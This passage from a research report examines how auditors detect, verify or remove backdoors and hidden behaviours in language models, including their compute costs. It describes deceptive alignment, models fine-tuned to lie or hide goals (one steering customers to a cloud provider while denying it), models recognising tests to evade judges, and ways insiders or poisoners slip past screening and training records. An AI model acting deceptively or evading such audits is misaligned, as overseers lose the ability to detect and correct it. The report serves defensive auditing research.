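The reverse is false, because a defender can win even when the functions can't be learned. Consider a large collection of random functions. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first, and the defender wins by default. But nobody can learn a random function from a limited number of examples. In another version, each function can make one exception to its random rule, so the attacker can always add a backdoor, but the defender only needs to check whether the input is that exception. Both examples are contrived, and the proof relies on an idealised model of computing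 in which every program can consult the same random function.

Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and outputs an answer at an endpoint, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k tests receives one input in 2ᵏ.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its output on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. On the trigger, the clean tree reaches a leaf after a questions and the tampered tree reaches one after b. At least one input in 2^(a+b) reaches both leaves, and the two trees disagree on all such inputs. The attacker's limit therefore requires a + b to be at least 60, so at least one of the leaves takes 30 or more questions to reach.

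A leaf reached only after 30 or more questions is almost certainly the tampered tree's. The clean tree has only 1,000 leaves, so a random input has at most a 1,000/2³⁰ chance, about one in a million, of reaching one that deep. The defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs 30 or more. Misses and false alarms each have a probability of about one in a million or less.

This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, whereas learning the tree would take many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like to find similar defences for other classes of function. One obstacle is a logical formula that differs from a clean one on a single input. Every part of the formula still receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so an auditor who looked only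 for rarely active parts would miss the difference.

The main negative result is about circuits, networks of simple logical operations that can represent essentially anything a neural network can. It holds if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. Obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly work out which of several equivalent designs it came from. Other researchers showed in 2021 how to do this under well-studied assumptions.

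If both assumptions hold, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance on circuits of polynomial size, whose number of operations is at most a fixed power of the input's length. This is true even if the defender is given the full circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power would win the same game, so the circuit contains the evidence, but extracting it takes too much computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defenders can protect circuits with very few layers.

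Even when an efficient defence exists, a budget that is guaranteed to cover it may be very large. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs designed to fool a classifier, and suggests that a defender needs at most about T² operations against an attacker who uses T, provided that any defence exists. The setting differs from a search for planted backdoors, and the rule ignores constant factors. But if something similar held for audits, 10²⁴ operations would be enough against an attacker who used 10¹², the number the running example uses to read five tokens. That is nearly as many as it took to train the model, although a defence that uses fewer operations might also work.

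### Do the theorems apply to real language models?

The theorems about language models come with conditions that current models don't meet. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to many more networks, but the developer must obfuscate the network before releasing it. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. The same paper explains that the 2022 white-box theorem doesn't carry over directly to ordinary trained models because it compares the suspect network with networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for trained weights.

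Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two modern kinds of image classifier, and the standard defences they tried couldn't neutralise them without making the models useless. But they only conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable. They also mention an earlier backdoor for language models whose trigger no efficient auditor can recover, even with access to the weights, though the auditor might still notice that someone had tampered with the model.

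A worst-case theorem also shows only that some undetectable backdoor exists, and existing scanners find many of the backdoors that researchers plant with poisoned data. The theorem is about detection, so it leaves open whether a developer could remove a backdoor without finding it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives the strongest argument that the worst case doesn't apply to poisoned models. When an attacker plants a backdoor with poisoned examples, the model has to learn from them which inputs count as triggers. An auditor with the same number of examples, each labelled as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the auditor to learn, it was also too hard for the model, so the attack fails. On this argument, recovering the rule takes about as much computing as planting it.

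Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that resembles a cryptographic function. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but on new examples both they and the auditor's models did no better than chance.

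This argument only works if the auditor has a representative set of triggered inputs. A company might have one in its logs after an attack, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor usually has none. Kaneko also tried using a trigger-inversion tool to collect examples for backdoors that required several strings to appear together. This worked with up to eight strings, but some runs failed with nine and most failed with ten, even though Kaneko gave the tool an advantage by telling it the planted output.

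The argument covers only attackers who rely on the labels of poisoned examples. That includes most outsiders and many people who fine-tune and republish models. It doesn't cover an insider or a republisher who edits the weights directly, or anyone who tailors the poisoned texts to a secret key. Every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method the argument doesn't cover. An auditor should therefore take the impossibility results more seriously when the suspect controlled the weights.

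### Could ordinary training hide a behaviour this well?

Christiano and colleagues are also interested in models that nobody tampered with. They use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training in order to act differently later. In this analogy, the clean function is a model that always cooperates, the tampered function is a deceptive model, and the trigger is any sign that training is over. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) explains that imagining an adversary amounts to a worst-case assumption about the training process.

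The circuit theorem may be less worrying in practice, because its proof needs a precise piece of cryptography that ARC considers ordinary training rather unlikely to produce. Kaneko's test of the rule that combined all 16 numbers fits this view, since the model failed to learn that rule even when the training examples were chosen to teach it.

The other reading is that training could produce something obfuscated in a looser sense. ARC points out that people still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks, despite years of trying. A deceptive model might therefore be hard to recognise in practice even if it uses no cryptography. This seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't apply to looser kinds of obfuscation, so better tools might still overcome them.

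The positive results don't transfer easily either. If a deceptive model differs from a cooperative one on fewer than about one training input in d, a defender with unlimited computing can win the game by training new copies and letting them vote. ARC argues that this condition would hold because training would correct more frequent differences. In the running example, a difference at exactly that rate would come up about 20 times in 2 trillion tokens. Twenty corrections may not be enough to remove it, since Souly and colleagues needed far more than 20 poisoned documents to plant even a simple backdoor.

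But that strategy works because the trigger is random and the new copies are unlikely to have seen it. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and similarly trained copies might learn the same reasoning. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may exploit this flaw in the analogy. They expect mechanistic defences to transfer better, because a monitor might detect the computation a model uses to conclude that training is over. They have few examples of such defences so far, and the clearest is the one for decision trees.

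An auditor who can watch the training has another advantage. In the circuit theorem, the attacker uses a secret key that would let a defender easily recognise the trigger. If a model becomes deceptive through ordinary training, no outsider is withholding such a key. The developer has the training data and can save copies of the model during training. Hilton suggests studying both to see when the behaviour appears.

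An auditor could afford to compare 100 successive copies of the running example, since activation matching would cost about $900 in total at the $9 per comparison estimated earlier. But an outside auditor often receives only the finished model, and an insider could destroy the records. ARC says only that, even with complete records, detection can "perhaps" become feasible, and nobody has yet shown how to do it.

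## Checking the training or cleaning the model instead of searching it

Instead of searching the finished model, an auditor could check how the developer trained it, or clean it so that any backdoor stops working, even one that nobody has found. Checking the training requires the developer's cooperation. Cleaning the model requires much less cooperation, but it is hard to know whether it worked.

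### Screening the training data

A developer can have a small classifier read every training text and discard those that look like poison. The cost grows in proportion to the data. On the running example, a classifier with 1 billion parameters takes

2 × 1 billion × 2 trillion = 4e21 FLOP

This takes about 0.3% of the training compute and costs about $8,500. A classifier as large as the model might judge subtle texts better, but it would take a third as much compute as training and cost about $850,000.

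False alarms matter less here than in an audit of the finished model, because nobody has to investigate them. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the running example's 2 billion documents, the developer could delete those 2 million and lose only 0.1% of the data.

Screening also makes an outsider's attack more expensive. If the classifier catches 99% of poisoned documents, the outsider needs 100 times as many to get 250 through. By the earlier estimate, that raises the number of attempts to post a comment from 190,000 to 19 million, and the cost from $190 to $19,000.

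A catch rate of 99% is probably optimistic, though. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a paragraph that favours one company over another looks like ordinary opinion. The classifier also reads one document at a time, so it may miss a document that is suspicious only because 249 others contain the same odd phrase.

Screening may not force the attacker to use a much more conspicuous trigger either. In the simple model that Seddik and Seddik solved, a trigger about 3.2 times stronger would make up for losing 99% of the poison.

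An insider can avoid the classifier by adding text after it has run. The developer might also show an outside auditor a different dataset from the one it used for training.

### Keeping a record of the training

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), statistical tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether it was trained on a particular text. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the developer collected during training.

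Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this, originally to settle disputes about who had trained a model. The developer logs:

- the model's weights at regular intervals
- which texts went into each training step
- a hash of those texts, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them
- settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights

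To check an interval of training, the verifier loads the weights saved at the start of the interval, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved weights. The two rarely match exactly because of small differences in hardware and software, so the verifier accepts any difference within a set tolerance.

Checking every interval would mean repeating all of the training, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes. Jia and colleagues check only the intervals in which the weights changed most, because a forger who invents part of the record will usually have to include a large change in the weights somewhere. If the developer in the running example saved the weights 1,000 times and the verifier repeated ten intervals, the check would take 1% of the training compute and cost $25,000. At two bytes per parameter, the saved weights would fill 200 terabytes.

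This scheme assumes that the forger wants to claim a model without paying to train it. Someone hiding a backdoor may be willing to pay for the whole training run, and can tamper with an interval in which the weights change little. Researchers have also found ways to fake these records. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved problems how to make them robust to attack and practical for the largest models.

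*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes checks designed to catch a developer who lies about the training data. The developer has to derive the order of the training texts from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character then reshuffles all the texts, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that would lead to the same weights.

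The verifier then tests what the model remembers. Models predict a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades later. For a text d and saved weights W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score should jump in the first weights saved after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer may not have used that text when the record says it did.

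Testing 1% of the texts takes 1.3% of the training compute, or about $33,000 in the running example, plus the cost of repeating any suspicious intervals. In experiments on GPT-2, the tests exposed a record that joined two training runs and another with invented weights.

The memorisation tests can't reveal extra texts that the developer left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Repeating the interval can reveal them if there are enough of them. Choi and colleagues detected extra computer code amounting to 5% of one interval, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 420,000 tokens, which would have been less than 0.1% of that interval. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

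### Replaying the training exactly

Small amounts of poison can escape detection because the verifier has to tolerate small differences. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) removes this tolerance by making training exactly repeatable, so even one changed bit counts as a mismatch. The developer commits to hashes of every step before the auditor chooses which steps to replay.

They tested this on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In accuracy tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. In a separate 100-step run, they falsified two entries in the log and skipped one update. The auditor drew ten steps at random and caught a false entry after replaying 34 steps, some of them more than once.

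The developer bears most of the cost. Exact repeatability and logging made fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, depending on text length. The same slowdown would add $340,000 to $1.3 million to the training bill in the running example, although nobody has shown that fine-tuning results carry over to a training run of that size.

The number of training steps an auditor has to sample depends on how many steps the attacker spread the changes across. If one step in 200 is false, the auditor has to sample 180 for a 90% chance of selecting it. If ten are false, sampling 41 is enough for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them.

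Suppose an insider scatters 250 undeclared documents at random across the running example's 1,000 intervals. About 220 intervals will contain at least one, so replaying ten random intervals, which costs $25,000, has about a 92% chance of catching the insider. If the insider puts all 250 documents in a single interval, the auditor has to replay 900 intervals for a 90% chance, which costs $2.3 million. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents are less effective when packed into the same batch, but an interval contains many batches, so the insider could spread the documents across batches within that interval.

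An auditor might save time by concentrating on steps where the logged loss or weight change looks unusual. In tests by Xia and colleagues on a 100-step run, this cut the audit time by 49% when they had altered the learning rate in five steps, and by 67% when they had altered it in ten. When they skipped five updates instead, the logged values at those steps looked normal, and the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. They also set the sample sizes using the number and position of the altered steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

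### When a correct record doesn't help

A perfect record proves only that the developer trained on the declared data. If that data contains poison, every check will still pass, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. An outsider's poison is nearly always in the declared data, because the developer doesn't know it is there. An insider can also leave poison in the declared data, as 250 documents among 2 billion. Records therefore complement screening but can't replace it.

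The developer also has to share its data, code and saved weights, which are trade secrets, and the verifier needs suitable hardware to repeat the training. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist in advance and nobody can set its order beforehand. This is a serious gap for models that get much of their final training this way.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that it followed a declared procedure without revealing the data or weights. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of these systems by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the running example's training would cost about $2.5 billion.

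*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this work by proving how well the finished model scores on texts chosen by an auditor. The operations measured in the paper took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof guarantees that the developer tested the right model, but the test would miss the same hidden behaviours as any other test with those texts.

These checks don't work for a model of unknown origin, because the developer has to keep the record during training and someone who downloads a model usually doesn't get one. For a fine-tuned model, Jia and colleagues require a record for the original model too, because otherwise an auditor could verify every step of the fine-tuning and still miss a backdoor that was already there.

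### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years after the proof that some backdoors are undetectable, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program does addition and subtraction on a clock face with many numbers, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y, but the program never receives the original question. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new values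 of u, the most common answer will almost certainly be correct.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, and the defender worries that one input contains a trigger. The defender chooses two other points on a straight line through that input, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The defender then runs the model on both points and extends the line through its two answers to estimate the answer for the original input. They repeat this several times and take the median estimate. The trigger never reaches the model, so the defender doesn't need to know what it is or see the weights.

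As the number of input variables increases, the number of questions stays the same but the error grows. With n variables, the basic method can make errors about n times larger. For polynomials of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of roughly (n × d²)^d, which is 160,000 for 100 variables and degree 2, ignoring constants.

The researchers also cover a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For these, the defender can use the suspect model to identify which combinations of inputs matter, then re-estimate the importance of each combination from clean data. This produces a complete replacement model, in some cases with much less computation than learning one from scratch.

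All these guarantees require the true answers to have a simple structure that the defender knows in advance. Language has no known structure like this. For example, nobody can work out the right answer to a question about tax law from the answers to two random questions. The defender could paraphrase each prompt before the model reads it, which might break up a secret phrase. But a trigger that depends on the prompt's topic would survive, and paraphrasing would add computation to every prompt.

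### Unlearning one backdoor to disable others

Backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, so a defender may need to train directly against them. This is easy when the trigger is known, because the defender can train the model on examples where the trigger appears and the response is normal. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning one backdoor this way also disables others.

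The researchers used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, become positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning any one of the triggers for German, capitals or lower case also disabled the French trigger. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect.

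The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the researchers unlearned other kinds of backdoor. Unlearning one backdoor seems to remove another when removing each requires similar changes to the model's activations. But measuring this similarity for a particular backdoor requires its trigger, so a defender can't use it to predict whether unlearning will remove an unknown one.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders plant their own backdoors and then train the model to unlearn them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's backdoors too. They found some support for this in a model that had acquired French and German backdoors during pretraining. They later added a lower-case backdoor, and unlearning it weakened the older two.

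This treatment is cheap. Unlearning took 20 training steps, each on 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 84 million tokens in total. On the running example, that would take 5e19 FLOP and cost about $106. Planting the defender's backdoors took 50 steps, so doing both would cost about $370.

The evidence is limited because all eight triggers had the same form. The models may have learned only to ignore strings of odd words, which would not help if the trigger were a topic or an ordinary phrase. A defender facing an unknown backdoor also can't check whether the treatment worked, because they don't have the trigger to test it with.

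Steering, which takes even less compute, adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it runs, to push it away from unwanted behaviour. In a November 2026 test on 16 backdoored models, steering with generic probe directions did no better than random. Although simple probes can detect some active backdoors, the directions they use can predict a behaviour without causing it.

Reese and colleagues' verdict in the final TrojAI report is that complete removal remains unsolved.

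### Comparing the alternatives

The table gives costs for the running example. Only unlearning and steering are available for a language model of unknown origin, and they have the weakest supporting evidence.

| Method | Cost | What the auditor needs | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | $8,500 | All the training data | Poison that looks ordinary, and text added after screening |
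| Memorisation tests | $33,000, plus repeating suspicious intervals | Data, code, settings and saved weights | Small undeclared additions, and poison in the declared data |
| Exact replay of ten intervals | $25,000, plus $340,000 to $1.3 million for the developer | The full training state, the data and matching hardware | Changes packed into a few intervals, and poison in the declared data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole training | $2.5 billion | Only the proof | Poison in the declared data |
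| Removal with a mathematical guarantee | No estimate for language models | Black-box access and a known, simple structure in the true answers | Language tasks |
| Planting and unlearning backdoors | $370 | The weights | Most fixed-sentence backdoors, and possibly other forms of trigger |
| Steering with generic directions | Almost nothing | White-box access | Did no better than random |

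## How auditing compute should scale with model size

The prices so far are for one model with 100 billion parameters. A larger model costs more to train and to audit, but the training cost grows faster. An auditor who runs the same tests on every new model will therefore spend a shrinking fraction of what the developer spends on training.

### The basic relation

Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, and an audit that reads or writes T tokens takes 2NT. The audit's share of training compute is therefore

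2NT / 120N² = T / (60N)

The table gives this share for three sizes of model, with costs at $2.74 per H100-hour.

| Parameters | Training cost | Cost of 1 billion audit tokens | Share of training | Tokens a 1% share buys | Cost of a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $25,000 | $42 | 0.17% | 6 billion | $250 |
| 100 billion | $2.5 million | $420 | 0.017% | 60 billion | $25,000 |
| 1 trillion | $250 million | $4,200 | 0.0017% | 600 billion | $2.5 million |

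When the model is ten times larger, the same audit takes ten times as much compute, but training takes 100 times as much. A fixed share of training compute therefore covers ten times as many audit tokens. The formula can't show whether the auditor needs the extra tokens.

### More data, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which reduces an audit's share of training compute. That share is T/(3D), where T is the number of tokens in the audit and D is the number of training tokens. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or almost 900 per parameter. A billion-token audit of that model would take 0.004% of its training compute, compared with 0.19% if Google had used 20 tokens per parameter.

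A mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion of its 1 trillion parameters on each token takes as much compute to train and audit as the running example, if the developer uses the same amount of data. But the auditor has to hold all the parameters in memory. At two bytes each, they fill 25 H100s instead of three. An auditor who analyses the weights directly also has ten times as many to check.

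Reinforcement learning makes training more expensive, and it also makes each test longer because the model learns to reason at length before it answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, gives an example in which a model learned to make good use of reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. If each exchange in a million-prompt audit grew from 1,000 tokens to 30,000, the computing cost would rise from $420 to $12,600. Even if reinforcement learning also doubled the cost of training, the audit's cost relative to the cost of training would rise from 0.017% to 0.25%.

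The thirtyfold figure is an extreme case and may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

### Four ways to set the budget

Some developers run **a constant number of tests**, whatever the model's size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios with 20 automated audits of each, so every model gets 320 audits. If none of them showed a violation, the developer could be 95% confident that the average violation rate across those scenarios was below about 0.9%. For a single scenario, with only 20 audits, the limit would be 14%. These limits are the same for models of any size. Using a constant number makes sense if larger models have no more hiding places that matter than smaller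 ones.

One rule is to set audit compute at a constant share of training compute, so that the number of audit tokens grows in proportion to the training data. This is reasonable if the number of places to hide a behaviour also grows in proportion to the data, for instance because each extra document is another chance to plant one. The rule is easy to apply, but if a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the audit is also halved, even though the model is no safer.

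**A share that rises with the stakes.** A simple calculation shows when this is justified. Suppose each test prompt costs c, the behaviour appears on a fraction p of prompts, and missing it would cause an expected loss of H. With n prompts, the total expected cost is

c × n + H × e^(−pn)

which is lowest when

n = ln(pH/c) / p

For a one-in-a-million behaviour with an expected loss of $1 million, at the running example's price of $0.00042 per prompt, the best n is 7.8 million prompts, which cost about $3,300. If the expected loss is ten times larger, the best n rises to only 10.1 million, because extra prompts soon add little to the chance of finding the behaviour.

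The answer changes if the loss is larger because ten times as many people use the model. A behaviour ten times rarer then does as much total harm as before, and the auditor needs 78 million prompts to look for it. The budget should therefore scale much more closely with the number of uses than with the harm per use. A rising share is justified only if use grows faster than the training data.

An auditor can keep testing until new problems become rare. A standard estimate of the chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of misbehaviour is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of prompts so far. If the auditor has found 12 kinds in a million prompts, and three of those appeared only once, the chance is about three in a million. This stopping rule works if problems range from easy to hard to find. It fails for a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the auditor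 finds no sign of it at any point in the search.

The table shows what each rule means for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data.

| Rule | Audit tokens | Audit compute | Share of training | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number of tests | Unchanged | 10 times | One tenth | Hiding places that matter don't multiply with size |
| Constant share | 10 times | 100 times | Unchanged | Hiding places grow in proportion to the training data |
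| Share rising with the stakes | More than 10 times | More than 100 times | Higher | Use grows faster than the training data |
| Stop when findings stop | Unknown in advance | Unknown in advance | Unknown in advance | Problems range gradually from easy to hard to find |

### Whether larger models have more hiding places

The number of possible triggers depends on the vocabulary and the trigger's length, not on the number of parameters. A larger model can learn more behaviours and more complicated conditions for producing them, but nobody has measured how the number of behaviours it could hide grows with its size.

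Some evidence suggests that the number of tests can stay constant as models grow. An attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size tested, and BAIT, which searches for the planted output, worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method whose cost doesn't depend on the number of possible triggers. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model in a restricted way on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, which makes hidden behaviours appear without the trigger. If the same set worked at every size, compute would grow in proportion to N. However, the experiments took place in controlled settings, and the paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

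A constant number of poisoned documents can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an auditor looks for poison by having the model reproduce its training texts, as Microsoft's scanner does, and that each document leaks in proportion to its frequency. If k documents are poisoned, the auditor has to generate about 3/k times as much text as the whole training set to be 95% sure of seeing one of them. That is T = 3D/k tokens, so the share of training compute is

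T / (3D) = 1/k

With 250 poisoned documents, the share is 0.4% at every model size. That would cost $10,000 on the running example and $1 million on a model with 1 trillion parameters. The number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the training data grows, which is the situation the constant-share rule is meant for. The cost could be lower, because backdoored models leaked poisoned examples more readily than other examples in Microsoft's tests. The auditor would also have to recognise one suspicious text among 24 million.

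Weight analysis is the clearest example of a method that works less well on larger models. TrojAI's contractors found that the statistical signs of a hidden behaviour were too faint in large models. More compute doesn't obviously help, because the auditor has already read every weight.

### Probes improve with size

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) directly measured how model size affects probes. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, to recognise false statements, harmful requests and four other things. They built pairs of examples that differed only in the words that decided the label, so that a probe couldn't succeed by spotting suspicious vocabulary.

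They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its ROC-AUC. For the task of recognising false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, with a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. With N in billions, it roughly followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Doubling the model's size cuts the error by 14%. The scaling exponent, which determines how quickly error falls as models grow, varies a lot between model families. Making a model ten times larger would remove about 60% of the error in the Qwen3.5 family but only about 21% in Ministral-3.

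Larger models also need fewer labels. With m labels, the error is about

E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + m√N)

The 500-million-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to bring its error halfway from the level of guessing to its best level, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. Running the larger model on its 240 examples takes only about four times as much compute as running the smaller one on its 8,200. The larger model has 144 times as many parameters, and training it would take over 20,000 times as much compute if both were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At 50 cents per label, labelling costs $4,100 for the smaller model and $120 for the larger one.

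These formulas are useful for planning for the next model size up. When Wu and Wei fitted them to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Extending the Qwen2.5 line to 1 trillion parameters gives an error of 0.033, but that is a guess because it is well outside the range they measured.

Research on lie detectors points the same way:

- *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a ROC-AUC that rose from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion.
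- *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) extends the range to 405 billion and finds that accuracy still tends to rise with size.
- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested nine models on spotting agents that secretly pursued a second task. Almost every probe improved with size in the two families where they could compare sizes.

### Why better probes don't settle the question

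In all these experiments, the auditor knew what kind of behaviour to look for and had examples of it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors without that advantage. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, four detectors did better on more capable models when the models were instructed to lie. The researchers then fine-tuned models with 27 billion parameters to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The balanced accuracy of three detectors fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. The fourth, which read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They call it an open question whether trained-in lying becomes easier to detect as models get larger.

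Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on some of the same models with more varied training data and probes that read many layers. One of their own models secretly steered business customers towards a particular cloud provider. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the instructions described the user as a business customer, but it caught only 2% of the denials when they described the user as being on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal then. A larger model might make the signal clearer when the behaviour is active, but an auditor still has to find the situation that activates it.

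The number of behaviours to check may matter more than the model's size. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares a single general-purpose probe with probes matched to each type of deception. Choosing the best general-purpose probe improved ROC-AUC by 0.032, while matching probes to types could improve it by 0.108. An auditor worried about 20 types of deception might need 20 sets of labels, regardless of the model's size.

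*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied all three resources. For lie detection in four language models, 100 transcripts plus one layer of activations gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without activations. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. On kinds of lie that the probes had not seen in training, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more training data often made this worse.

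In another experiment, the developer of small classifiers sometimes reported the answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing with any amount of data or compute tested. No rule for scaling compute helps in such a case, because the auditor needs access to more than the final answers.

### Longer tasks need longer tests

A hidden behaviour in an AI agent might appear only near the end of a long job, so the auditor has to let the agent get that far. The best measurements of how long this takes come from tests of ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave 12 models much larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. The effect depended heavily on the task:

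| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

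A model counted as having levelled off if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to its score. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off by 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. A token budget that was enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, even if the two are the same size.

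According to *More compute, more capability*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. This relationship comes from cybersecurity and software tasks and varies widely between tasks.

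In the running example, one attempt of 50 million tokens costs about $21. At that length, a billion tokens covers only 20 tests instead of a million. If all 20 are clean, the auditor can rule out only behaviours that appear in more than about 14% of attempts. A million such tests would cost $21 million, over eight times as much as training the model.

These curves also show a problem with ending an audit when it stops producing new findings. AISI found that success on cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the compute budget doubled, so each gain took twice as much compute as the one before, with no natural place to stop. In another case, no model could complete a simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor who gave up at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do it. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by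 checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Nobody has yet drawn such curves for hidden behaviours.

Long texts cost more to audit than the basic formulas predict, because the formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to all the others. With that computation included, reading a single text of a million tokens would cost about $5.70 in the running example instead of 42 cents, unless the model uses a method that needs less computation. Longer texts also allow more kinds of trigger, since a trigger could depend on two passages that are far apart. Any estimate of how many extra tests this requires would be a guess.

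### Models that recognise tests

If the auditor discards every test that the model recognises, and the model recognises a fraction r of them, getting n usable tests takes

n / (1 − r)

attempts. At r = 50%, the cost doubles. At 98.9%, the lowest rate at which GPT-5.2 recognised any type of conventional evaluation in OpenAI's study, the auditor would need 91 times as many attempts. That would raise the price of a 3-million-prompt audit from $1,260 to about $115,000.

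The developer drops any *Beam* audit in which the judge thinks the model recognised the test. But if the model recognises a test without showing it, the judge can't tell, and the auditor counts the model's good behaviour as evidence of safety.

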